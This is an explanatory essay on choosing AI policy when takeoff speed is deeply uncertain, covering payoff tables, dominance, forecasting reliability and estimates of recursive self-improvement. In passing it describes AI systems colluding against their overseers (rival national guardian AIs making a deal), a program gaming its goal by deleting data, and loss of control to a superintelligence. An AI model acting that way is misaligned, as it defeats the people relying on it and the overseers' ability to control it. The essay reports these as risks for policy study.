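# Decision rules for AI policy when the speed of takeoff is deeply uncertain

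## The choice between AI policies when the speed of takeoff is uncertain

AI policy consists of the laws, public spending and institutions through which governments shape how people build and use artificial intelligence (AI). Much of it depends on a forecast of how fast AI will improve once it can do roughly what humans can do, and nobody can check that forecast yet. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A takeoff is fast if it takes months or a few years, and slow if it takes decades. The speed of takeoff is separate from its start date, so a fast takeoff could begin in 2028 or in 2060.

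The speed of takeoff matters for policy because it limits how much a government can learn during it. In a slow takeoff, officials can see a problem appear, debate it, pass a law and amend the law if it misfires, roughly as countries did with cars. In a fast takeoff, they would have to rely on whatever laws, staff and safeguards they had when it began. Some measures help in either case, but others help in one and cause harm in the other. People who have studied the question for years disagree about which case to expect.

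A *decision rule* is a procedure for choosing among policies, given the possible futures and the payoffs. Two examples are "pick the policy with the highest average payoff" and "pick the policy whose worst outcome is least bad", which can lead to different choices on the same facts. The policies, futures and payoffs must be listed before any rule can be applied, and much of the argument over AI policy is about that list.

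### The dispute over resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a widely read essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) expect AI to change the economy over decades, even if the underlying methods improve abruptly. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products, adoption, and wider spread through the economy, and they argue that each stage has its own speed limit. One of their main precedents is electric power, whose productivity gains hardly showed in the statistics for nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station, because factory owners first had to redesign whole buildings around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor reject fast takeoff, though they present their picture as the median outcome and put no probability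 on it.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour a policy that puts resilience first, using Marchant and Stevens's definition of resilience as the capacity of a system to deal with harm. Such a policy builds society's capacity to absorb AI shocks while leaving development and diffusion largely unrestricted. For example, a model cannot distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from that of a thief who wants to trick people into giving up their passwords. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore place the defences against phishing in email filters, browsers, operating systems and staff training. They would likewise place defences against bioweapons at the point where somebody tries to buy the materials.

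They oppose *nonproliferation*, meaning policies that limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI. Examples include export controls on chips, licences to build powerful models, and bans on open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download and run. Nonproliferation is one form of *restriction*, a policy that limits who may build or release powerful AI, or how fast.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, answered in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Its members expect that within two to ten years AI will enter a loop of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. They argue that the boldest adopters set the pace of diffusion, and that the adopters who matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces, which don't have to wait for more cautious adopters such as hospitals.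 They predict a smooth but very steep rise in AI progress rather than a sudden jump.

The policy argument in AI Futures Project's reply holds even if the forecast is wrong. The group recalls how the economist Tyler Cowen, in early March 2020, described two ways of thinking about the new coronavirus. Some people extrapolated its growth, and they turned out to be right. Others thought the bad scenarios relied on too many unproven assumptions, and reasoned, sensibly enough, that most of the world does not change very quickly most of the time. AI Futures Project also asks what a government should do if the crisis is 25, 50 or even 200 years away, and points to nuclear power, public debt, antibiotic resistance and housing as cases where people now wish their predecessors had started sooner. This reasoning rests on an *asymmetric-cost argument*, which holds that preparing for a fast takeoff that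 never comes is a much smaller mistake than failing to prepare for one that does.

That argument works well against anyone who treats uncertainty as a reason to do nothing, but less well against Narayanan and Kapoor, who want a great deal of preparation and disagree about which preparations would do little harm. They think drastic restrictions would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology, so such restrictions would be a poor form of insurance.

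The two camps also agree on more than their slogans suggest. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay by Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), defines "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as AI systems that can learn, adapt and work on their own at least as well as top humans. Both sides accept that if somebody built and deployed such systems within the next decade, the result would not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor add that their own framework would then have failed or stopped being useful. The three *AI 2027* forecasters gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for strong AGI, while Narayanan and Kapoor did not expect it any time soon. Each camp disputes whether the other's future is coming but can more or less describe it, which is enough to write both futures down side by side.

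### What kind of uncertainty this is

A gambler at a roulette table faces *risk*: she can list the outcomes and give each one a probability. People face *Knightian uncertainty* when they can list the outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. The term comes from the economist Frank Knight, who drew the distinction in 1921. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) treats the difference as a matter of degree. Officials who know only that the chance of some harm lies between 10% and 20% face what Sunstein calls bounded uncertainty. A narrow enough range amounts to risk, while officials with a range of 1% to 99% know almost nothing. Under ignorance, which is more extreme still, people cannot even name the harms.

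Sunstein borrows an example from the philosopher Jon Elster. A political scientist, if pressed, would give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but probably no one would act on the number. Narayanan and Kapoor think probabilities of AI catastrophe are not much better, but others strongly disagree.

*Deep uncertainty* is broader than Knightian uncertainty and covers any situation in which the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities, the model of the world or the value of the outcomes. Suppose one adviser puts the chance of fast takeoff at 2%, another puts it at 60%, and both are sure of their estimates. Neither adviser is in a state of Knightian uncertainty, but the minister who has to act on their advice is deeply uncertain because they disagree about the probability.

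In AI policy, the parties dispute the probabilities, the effects of each policy, and how to value the outcomes. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a policy's effects are uncertain in direction as well as size. Nobody has a reliable way to count the benefits a country forgoes when it limits access to AI, and a limit meant to prevent a catastrophe could make one more likely. Some people assign human extinction an almost unlimited negative value because it would prevent every life that might have followed. Others hold that a state may not limit freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and it is unclear what number to assign to breaking that principle.

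Setting the choice out in a table forces people to say whether they disagree about a policy, a future or a number, but it does not settle these disagreements.

### Which measures pose a dilemma

For policymakers, the most awkward claim in *AI as Normal Technology* is that defences against one future can worsen another. Guarding against an out-of-control superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, seems to call for concentrating power and control over the technology. Guarding against people who use AI for terrorism, cyberwarfare or exploitation calls for spreading power, which often means making strong AI more widely available. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore doubt that compromise will work. A country that did half of each might end up with a concentrated market and controls that people can get around.

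The claim covers fewer measures than one might think, though. Narayanan and Kapoor sort the measures that build resilience into four groups:

- **Broad societal resilience:** protecting the free press, fair labour markets and other foundations of democracy.
- **Prerequisites for defence and policymaking:** research on AI risks, transparency rules for developers of high-stakes systems, technical expertise in government, international cooperation and public understanding of AI.
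- **Defences that help whatever AI becomes:** early warning systems, defences against known AI risks, incentives for defenders such as software developers to adopt AI, reporting of adverse events, and legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers.
- **Measures that help if AI is normal but might make a superintelligence harder to control:** more competition, including through open model releases, wide availability of AI for defence, and several regulators in place of one.

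They describe everything except the last group as "no regret" policies, and their opponents mostly agree. AI Futures Project also recommends transparency requirements, whistleblower protections, incident reporting and international cooperation, and calls the other side "maybe 75% allies". In the joint essay, Kapoor and colleagues add independent audits, legal safe harbours for outside researchers and more technical capacity in government. They also agree that governments should watch for a secret burst of rapid progress inside an AI company, so sceptics of fast takeoff have endorsed a precaution against it.

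A decision rule is of little use when people with very different expectations about the speed of takeoff want the same measures. A measure included in every policy adds to every policy's score, so it doesn't change the ranking unless it adds much more to some policies than to others.

Even among the "no regret" policies, research and early warning cost money, and transparency rules require some effort from companies. One item on the list, encouraging defenders to adopt AI, is also less safe than the rest. It helps against human attackers, but AI Futures Project objects that it does nothing if the defenders' own AI systems are misaligned, meaning they act against what their users intend. In the project's worst scenario, the American and Chinese systems that were supposed to guard against each other make a deal.

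The real dilemma is therefore over the last group and restriction. Open-weight release is the clearest case, because it gives hospitals and small firms the same tools as their attackers but nobody can reverse it. Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to pursue this last group cautiously for now and to improve their readiness to change course if AI's trajectory changes. Improving readiness costs money now and helps mainly if Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast is wrong, so this advice already moves them slightly towards their opponents.

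### The payoff table

A *payoff table* is a grid that gives the value of each policy in each possible future. To build one, an analyst lists the policies and futures, scores each policy in each future on one scale, and strikes out any policy that another policy beats in every future.

Three policies are enough to show how the rules differ. *Resilience* is the programme that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, which includes open releases. *Restriction* means something like licensing powerful models and banning open-weight releases. A *hedge* falls between the two and causes a modest loss now to reduce the loss if takeoff is fast.

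Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, describe one version of a hedge, in which governments hold off from heavy regulation for now while building the institutions, recruiting the experts, and securing the flexible legal powers and information they would need to regulate competently at short notice. Winter and Bullock want to start now because these preparations take years, and a government that waits until the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late. They would deny that this is a compromise in the sense that worries Narayanan and Kapoor, since a government can prepare to regulate AI without centralising control of it.

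The futures need more careful definition than the policies, because each column in the table should describe something that the choice of policy cannot change. Otherwise, the same effect is counted twice. "Fast takeoff" therefore means that AI would take off fast if governments left it largely alone. Any slowing caused by a licensing regime belongs in the score for Restriction. "Slow takeoff" has to represent the world that Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but it fits only loosely, because they predict slow effects on society even if AI's abilities improve rapidly.

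The third future is a slow takeoff in which centralised control of AI fails or is abused. An agency might lose the model files it guards, or a government might use its licensing powers against its critics.

| Policy | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff, central control fails or is abused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Resilience | 100 | −500 | 80 |
| Hedge | 80 | −250 | 50 |
| Restriction | −100 | −150 | −600 |

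All the numbers are invented so that we can apply different decision rules to the same figures. Zero stands for a society about as well off as today's, and 100 for the gains from a few decades in which AI spreads and people adapt. Later calculations use only slow takeoff and fast takeoff, unless the third future is named.

Resilience does best if takeoff is slow, because people get the benefits of AI with few limits and have defences against the ordinary harms. It does worst if takeoff is fast, because strong models are everywhere, nobody can recall them, and the government has little power to slow anything down. If central control fails, Resilience scores only 20 points lower than in the ordinary slow takeoff, because there was little central control to begin with.

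Hedge gives up 20 points in the slow takeoff because it requires testing and staff and adds some friction, but it halves the loss in the fast takeoff. Winter and Bullock would consider the 20-point reduction too large. They expect taxpayers to bear the cost and the effect on innovation to be negligible, so they might score Hedge at 95 or 98 in the slow takeoff instead of the table's 80.

Restriction is the hardest row to score because the word covers such different measures. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, call export controls on chips a modest intervention and are alarmed only by "extraordinary" ones. They consider a measure more extraordinary the more it acts on anticipated harms, burdens companies that are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The −100 is for a measure that ranks high on that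 scale. Winter and Bullock cite nuclear power as a precedent for large hidden harm. They think overregulation kept dirtier energy in use and that the resulting air pollution probably caused hundreds of thousands of early deaths.

Restriction has the best score in the fast takeoff, but at −600 it is still bad. The country has forgone benefits, and the restrictions leak. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that the most advanced models are at most a few months ahead of what the public can get. If central control fails, all the protection that Restriction relied on is lost.

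Readers who think −500 is far too mild for a future that could kill everyone, or −100 far too harsh for a licensing law, can substitute their own figures and see which conclusions still hold.

### Dominance

One policy *dominates* another when it does better in every future. It dominates weakly when it does at least as well in every future and better in at least one. Suppose a fourth policy, Neglect, in which the government neither restricts AI nor builds defences, scores 60 in the slow takeoff, −600 in the fast one and 40 if central control fails. Resilience scores higher in all three futures, so it dominates Neglect, and we can rule Neglect out.

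That verdict holds whatever probabilities a person assigns to the three futures, because Resilience scores higher in each one and so has a higher weighted average. To establish dominance, people only need to agree on how the policies rank within each column, which is far easier than agreeing on whether a catastrophe is worth −500 or −5,000.

Dominance eliminates Neglect but none of the other three policies. Resilience is best in the slow takeoff, followed by Hedge and then Restriction, and the order is reversed in the fast takeoff. Each of the three does worse than another in at least one scenario, so policymakers need a further rule to choose among them.

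The test also goes wrong if a policy can change which future arrives. Imagine a treaty to slow AI down that scores 90 in a slow takeoff and −510 in a fast one, ten points below Resilience both times. Dominance strikes it out. But now suppose that the treaty cuts the chance of a fast takeoff from 30% to 10%. On average it yields

0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × 510 = 30,

while Resilience yields

0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 500 = −80.

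The treaty was the better policy, but the table's columns were defined wrongly. If "fast takeoff" means that AI would take off fast when left alone, the treaty's score for that future includes its main benefit, and the treaty is no longer dominated.

### How people set the table up wrongly

Omitting a policy from the comparison can change which one a decision rule selects. Debates about restriction often compare open access with a ban on open models that leaves the big companies unrestricted. The AI Futures Project calls this a strawman. Its members expect corporate AI to become dangerous long before open models do, and they favor regulating the companies, or treaties under which, say, the United States and China both slow down. They argue that this kind of restriction reduces both the concentration of power and the risk of catastrophic misalignment. If they are right, the table lacks a row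 for a policy that would score much better than −600 when central control fails. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that such a policy is impractical because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, training keeps getting cheaper, and enforcement would require unprecedented international coordination.

Governments can also choose to wait. Sunstein quotes the guidance that American regulators followed until 2023, which was to consider deferring a decision, as an explicit alternative, while they gathered data. It included a warning that delay has costs. With AI, the evidence needed to settle how fast takeoff will be may also appear only after takeoff has started. Deferral looks better when a government uses the time to learn more, and Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments fund research and require monitoring of AI use and failures.

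The table's 100 for resilience applies only if the government actually builds the defences. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that American policy on resilience has been underwhelming, and as of May 2026 they had yet to see concrete federal action even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency and auditing. They blame weak state capacity, but would still rather repair it than use emergency powers. That may be the right long-term aim, but a country that rejects restriction in favour of resilience and then doesn't fund resilience has chosen Neglect.

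The analysis also leaves out some possible futures. A takeoff that lasts ten or twelve years is neither fast nor slow on the definitions above, and AI progress could stall before any takeoff begins. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, raises the possibility that AI could transform society slowly and still be unlike any earlier technology, because it replaces human thought where earlier inventions only assisted it. Governments would then have time to adapt, but paid human work might still lose much of its value, so 100 looks too high for any policy that assumes people will simply move to new jobs. The critique still allows that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct for other reasons. It stresses the danger of slowing defensive AI while adversaries speed up offensive AI.

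No list of futures will be complete. As a small example, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* notes that the harmful effects of chatbots that flatter their users surprised most observers, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections has not materialised. Adding a future to the list can rescue a policy that looked dominated, but it cannot make an undominated policy dominated. Anyone who rules out policies on the basis of two futures should therefore check the rejected policies again when somebody thinks of a third.

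Another mistake is to measure a policy's benefits against a world in which nobody does any safety work. Suppose that world would score −700 in a fast takeoff. Measured from there, Hedge saves 450 points, but Resilience, which scores −500, would save 200 of them anyway. The gain from choosing Hedge over Resilience is therefore 250. In the real world, some safety work is already required. Winter and Bullock note that California and New York require the developers of the most advanced models to publish their policies on catastrophic risk, and that the European Union's code of practice has similar provisions. Staffing, at least, is still low. AI Futures Project's rough estimate in 2025 implied about 125 researchers on catastrophic misalignment across all companies, against more than 400 people working on bias, privacy and fairness at Microsoft alone.

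The same mistake can also bias the analysis against restriction. A critic who assumes that AI spreads without friction will estimate very large losses from restricting it. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor themselves argue that most high-risk sectors already have strict rules and that useful applications will take decades to spread. If so, some of the benefits delayed by a limit on the most advanced models would not have arrived soon anyway, and −100 may overstate the loss.

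The last fault is to count only the benefits of restriction or only its harms. Supporters count the extra time it provides, but tend to leave out that it can take good tools away from defenders, shut independent researchers out of the most advanced models, and leave thousands of products dependent on one model and exposed to the same flaws. Winter and Bullock add that research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian states, and that a richer society may be better at averting catastrophes of every kind. Opponents leave out the benefits of delay. Yet Kapoor and Narayanan grant that limits on access might help in the short run and that evaluating models before release could give defenders time to prepare, so even on their view the extra months have some value if somebody uses them.

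The −150 for Restriction in a fast takeoff is the sum of helpful and harmful effects. If the harmful effects were strong enough to push that figure below −250, Hedge would beat Restriction in all three futures, and Restriction would be ruled out whatever the odds of a fast takeoff. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to claiming this when they write that nonproliferation worsens AI risks in the long run. Their best evidence, however, comes from defending against human attackers. It includes computer worms that spread because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows, and security tools that ended up helping defenders more than intruders. Neither case involves a system that works against the people defending themselves with it, which is the danger that AI Futures Project has in mind.

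## Deciding whether probabilities of a fast takeoff can be used

The payoff table gives a value for each policy in a slow and a fast takeoff, but not the probability of either. A government with a trustworthy probability could use it to weight those values and compare the policies' averages. People who study AI disagree sharply about whether any such probability can be trusted, and they are often arguing about different events.

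People conflate three events: the arrival of AGI by some date, a fast takeoff once AI is roughly at human level, and human extinction caused by AI. AGI could arrive in 2030 and then take decades to improve much further. A fast takeoff could end well. AI could also help somebody cause a catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, without any takeoff. The table needs the probability of a fast takeoff, and an estimate of extinction risk gives little information about that probability.

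### The case against extinction forecasts

The best-known criticism of such probabilities is about forecasts of extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that a government that limits people's freedom must explain why, and that a probability can't serve as an explanation unless the forecaster can show how she arrived at it. They don't object to researchers or companies making such forecasts. They also warn that multiplying a guessed probability by enormous stakes resembles Pascal's wager, but they mainly object to the guess itself. They say a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by induction, by deduction, or by asking for trust in her judgement.

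Induction relies on similar past cases, which forecasters call a *reference class*. An insurer predicts one driver's accident risk from the records of other drivers in the same city. The right class is never obvious. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, points out that a Greek exit from the euro looked unique in 2015 but could also be treated as a failed negotiation or as a country leaving an international agreement. Narayanan and Kapoor think human extinction from AI is far more unusual. People have compared it to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that kill many people, but none of these cases shows whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

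Deduction relies on a trusted model of how the event comes about. Asteroids are the best example, because scientists can give odds for an impact that nobody has ever seen. They extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from thousands of small ones, and they use data from nuclear weapons tests to help estimate how big an impact would darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. AI has no equivalent physics. Some researchers have estimated how much computing AGI would need from the number of computations in a human brain, but the assumptions are much shakier, and the estimate doesn't address whether people would lose control.

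That leaves judgement. A forecaster who cannot show her working can still point to her record, as a good stock-picker might.

### Why a track record is hard to use

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters to show how little a track record would reveal. F knows the true probability of every event she forecasts, and reports it. G also knows the true probabilities but never reports less than 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. They forecast different sets of events, and in each set the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. F is the better forecaster, because G overestimates very unlikely events, which is the kind of error that would matter for extinction.

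Suppose a judge scores them with the logarithmic rule, under which a forecaster receives the logarithm of the probability she gave to what actually happened. Somebody who says 90% scores −0.11 if the event happens and −2.30 if it doesn't. G differs from F only on events with a true probability below 1%, which make up one event in a hundred. Even on those events, F's expected advantage is at most about 0.01. Across all events, her advantage is therefore on the order of

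0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.

Luck can easily hide a gap that small. Individual scores have a variance of roughly 0.1, so the average of N scores has a standard deviation of about √(0.1/N). With ten million forecasts, the standard deviation is 0.0001, as large as the gap. With a hundred million, it falls to about 0.00003, and F's lead starts to be distinguishable from luck. Under the Brier score, which uses the squared difference between forecast and outcome, the judge would need on the order of a trillion forecasts.

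The figure of a hundred million questions depends heavily on F and G answering different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the effect of luck would cancel out, because a surprising event would worsen both their scores. On the same assumptions, around a hundred thousand shared questions would then be enough to tell them apart, or around a thousand if every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%. That would be a large project but a possible one, so G's error could be detected.

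Even a good record on a thousand questions about rare floods and coups would not show that a forecaster can predict AI extinction. Few people would believe someone with a superb record on elections if she announced that aliens would land within a year, because skill at one does not imply skill at the other. A forecast of extinction also could not be scored if it came true, because nobody would be alive to score it.

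Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published numbers are too high, because people who fear AI are more likely to join the AI safety community or take up forecasting. Scoring rules may also inflate forecasts. A forecaster who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 2% or 0.02% scores best by reporting the mean, 1.01%, although most of us would not call that her typical view. This objection to scoring rules is weak, because an expected-value calculation also needs the mean. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside reasons why forecasts might be too low, because they place the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom. But their claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction is also a judgement about probabilities.

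### Estimates built from smaller events

*Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Tokson, 2024) argues that human extinction has no precedent, but the steps that might lead to it do. Somebody would have to build an AI with general abilities beyond ours, its goals would have to conflict with ours, and it would have to wipe us out or displace us. For the first step, a forecaster can look at chess, Go and the other fields where machines already beat people. For the second, she can look at a program that was meant to sort data quickly but deleted the data instead, because that was quicker. For the third, she can look at invasive species and at humanity's own effect on other animals, which are going extinct at between 100 and 1,000 times the historical rate. She can then estimate the probability of each step and multiply the estimates together.

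The method is sound as long as each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The trouble is that the uncertainty multiplies as well. Suppose reasonable people put the first step between 50% and 90%, the second between 10% and 50%, and the third between 5% and 50%. These figures are invented, but the ranges are not especially wide. The product then runs from

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.25%

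to

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 22.5%,

a ninety-fold spread. Breaking the event up helps people find out which step they disagree about, which is worth a good deal, but it doesn't give a number that a sceptic has to accept.

Tokson prefers to judge policies by their worst outcome rather than their average outcome, so he does not need a precise probability. Governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification with rough estimates. He adds that many existing laws rest on beliefs that reasonable people could reject, so Narayanan and Kapoor's principle would rule out far more than AI regulation.

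Professional forecasters tend to make a more modest defence of numbers, which is that they reveal disagreements that words can hide. One reader may take "negligible" to mean 1% and another may take it to mean one in a billion. Numbers also make it easier to follow a changing situation. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the crowd's probability that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, about two weeks before the invasion. But that question had a near deadline and daily news, and extinction by 2100 has neither. Numbers also don't always remove vagueness. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by citing her 15% estimate of AI doom as a sign of optimism.

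### Whether every choice implies a probability

Some economists think the dispute doesn't matter, because people reveal their probabilities through their choices. Milton Friedman argued that we may treat people as if they assigned a number to every conceivable event. The statistician Leonard Savage formalized this idea in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if she assigned one probability to each event and one value to each outcome, and picked the option with the highest expected value.

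In *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, Phillips-Robins (2022) draws on Friedman to reject deep uncertainty as a concept for policymakers. He uses the term only for cases where nobody can give a numerical probability, not for disagreement. His example is a commuter who says she cannot put a number on the chance of a terrorist attack on the New York subway tomorrow. She still takes the train, but would stay home if she thought the chance was more than negligible.

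A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose an adviser says that the chance of a fast takeoff is 40% and the chance of anything else is 70%. She should be willing to pay $40 for a ticket that pays $100 if takeoff is fast, and $70 for a ticket that pays $100 if it is not. She spends $110 and gets back $100 in either case. To avoid such losses, she needs probabilities that obey the standard rules of probability, including the rule that the chances of all the alternatives add up to 100%.

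A person can refuse to bet, and Phillips-Robins concedes that most people would refuse a stranger's wagers on outlandish events. But a government cannot avoid a decision about AI, since doing nothing is also a policy, and society bears the loss if the government chooses badly.

The standard answer is that being able to get a number from somebody is no reason to act on it. Elster's Norway example, which Sunstein also uses, makes this point. The legal scholars Jacob Gersen and Adrian Vermeule say that numbers obtained by brute force lack "any credible epistemic warrant", meaning there is no good reason to believe them.

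The two advisers from earlier put the probability of a fast takeoff at 2% and 60%. If they assign 98% and 40%, respectively, to all other outcomes, nobody can make a Dutch book against either of them. The Dutch book argument is a reason to keep one's probabilities consistent, but it can't establish whose are right. A choice doesn't reveal an exact probability either. A government that picks Hedge over Resilience might think a fast takeoff fairly likely, or it might have no probability in mind and want to avoid the worst score in the table.

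Phillips-Robins replies that rules of thumb suffer from the same biases as probability estimates, so officials should try to make better estimates. That is good advice for an official making up her own mind, but it helps less when she has to justify a costly law to people who accept the other adviser's number. He also wants a plausible case in words whenever an analysis depends on a tiny chance of an enormous loss, so even he would not base the decision on the number alone.

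### What forecasters have said

Both sides still cite the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with excellent records on shorter-range questions, spent months trying to persuade each other. The experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. The middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. A quarter of the superforecasters gave more than 1%, and another quarter gave figures close to zero. Few people changed their minds, even though participants could earn money for persuading others. Tokson cites a survey in which most AI experts gave 10% or more, which is hard to reconcile with a median of 3% and suggests that estimates depend heavily on who is asked and how.

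Forecasts of AGI's arrival have moved earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews these forecasts for the research organisation RAND. Language models largely drafted the review, and researchers checked it. It found that the central estimates from prediction markets and from models based on computing power fall in the 2030s. Some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI companies, expected AGI within one to four years. The latest large survey of AI researchers in the review dates from 2023, which is old for this field. Its median forecasts were 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The 69-year gap comes partly from the difference between having a capable machine and putting it to work, and partly from how the questions were worded.

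Older forecasts of when AGI would arrive give little reason for confidence. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that it would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 changed the date to 2040 (AI Futures Project, *AI Futures Model*, 2025). Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from earlier forecasts that had failed. Forecasts made with several different methods have recently shifted towards earlier dates, which is some evidence that the shift reflects real progress. However, the shift concerns when a takeoff might start, not how long it would last.

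Forecasts of takeoff speed are rarer, and forecasters mean different things by "fast". The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it takes minutes to days and "moderate" if it takes months to years. The fast column in the payoff table includes his moderate takeoff. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if the economy doubles in four years before it ever doubles in one, so even his slow takeoff would be extraordinarily fast by historical standards.

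The closest thing to a forecast of takeoff speed comes from METR (2025), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. It asked about *effective compute*, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power. Experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute would speed up threefold by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%. When told to suppose that AI systems had beaten human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, experts gave 20.5% and superforecasters gave 18%. So the two groups differed partly over whether AI would become that capable, and much less over what would follow if it did.

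Neither 8% nor 20% should go straight into the payoff table, because a threefold acceleration might not last and a fast takeoff might begin after 2029. The forecasts also date from August 2025. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human help. His forecast doesn't cover whether automated research would produce a fast takeoff.

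### Whether AI research feeds on itself

Researchers can now measure parts of the recursive self-improvement loop that would drive a fast takeoff, in which AI helps to find the more efficient algorithms behind the next AI. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when this loop would make progress keep speeding up even if the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. They call that *self-sustaining acceleration*. In their model it happens when

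return to research × extra research per point of AI capability × points of capability per unit of algorithmic progress > 1.

One estimate puts the return to research at about 1, because research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have each roughly tripled every year. Capability is measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. That score rises by an estimated 6.5 points each time efficiency grows by a factor of 2.7. The missing middle term, which is the proportional gain in AI research productivity from each extra point of capability, therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

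To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from February 2025, with the later Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of that period and made them four times as productive by the end. Each point therefore added roughly 9% to productivity, since 1.09^16 is about 4. The product is then about 0.09 × 6.5, or 0.6, which is below the threshold. Productivity would have had to rise about tenfold over those 16 points to reach it.

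Even the 9% is probably too high. The fourfold gain comes from Anthropic engineers' own reports, and speeding up engineers does not speed up research by the same factor, because experiments also need computing power. But an average over the whole period can hide a recent rise. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. In April 2026, another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, beat human researchers at choosing what to do next in 64% of cases, compared with 50% for the company's 2025 models. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes how one researcher, who had expected AI to progress a little more slowly in 2026 than in 2025, now expects it to progress faster, partly because AI has become more useful for AI research.

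Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop does not yet sustain itself but may do so soon. Shortages of computing power or data could hold it back, and the easy improvements may run out. AI might also get much better at narrow, checkable tasks such as optimising code without improving as quickly at messier work. Even a self-sustaining loop might not produce a fast takeoff, because it could weaken again. A fast takeoff could also happen without one if companies kept adding chips and researchers.

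Takeoff speed meets Narayanan and Kapoor's tests for forecasting better than extinction does, because there are trends to extrapolate, a model that people can check and intermediate milestones that will show who was right. But Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no direct evidence on the middle term, and AI companies hold most of the data that would settle it. Some probabilities look unreasonable given the current evidence, but there isn't yet enough of it to choose a single one.

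### Ranges, and how much anyone knows

A single probability doesn't show how much evidence supports it. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggests also asking experts for the evidence for and against. Suppose you have seen only three sides of a fair six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star could be anywhere from one in six to four in six, depending on the sides you haven't seen.

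One of the six sides certainly has a star, so the evidence in favour is 1/6, which Lohn calls *Belief*. Two sides certainly don't, so at most four could, and the *Plausibility* of a star is 4/6. The gap of 3/6 is ignorance about the three unseen sides. Somebody who had to name one probability might look only at the three sides she has seen and say 1/3. 1/6, 4/6 and 1/3 are all reasonable answers to different questions.

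For AI risk, Lohn writes an expert's view as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Then

Belief = C,

Plausibility = 1 − N,

Probability = C / (C + N).

One study found that a group worried about AI put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 25%, while a sceptical group put it at 0.1%. The worried group's 25% could stand for [0.25, 0.75, 0], where the numbers are the belief committed to extinction, the belief committed against it, and the belief left uncommitted. This describes people who think they know the odds and consider extinction fairly unlikely. The 25% could equally stand for [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], which describes people who know almost nothing and whose little evidence favours survival three to one. Extinction is 25% plausible on the first reading and 99.7% plausible on the second, so a minister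 would want to know which one the group meant.

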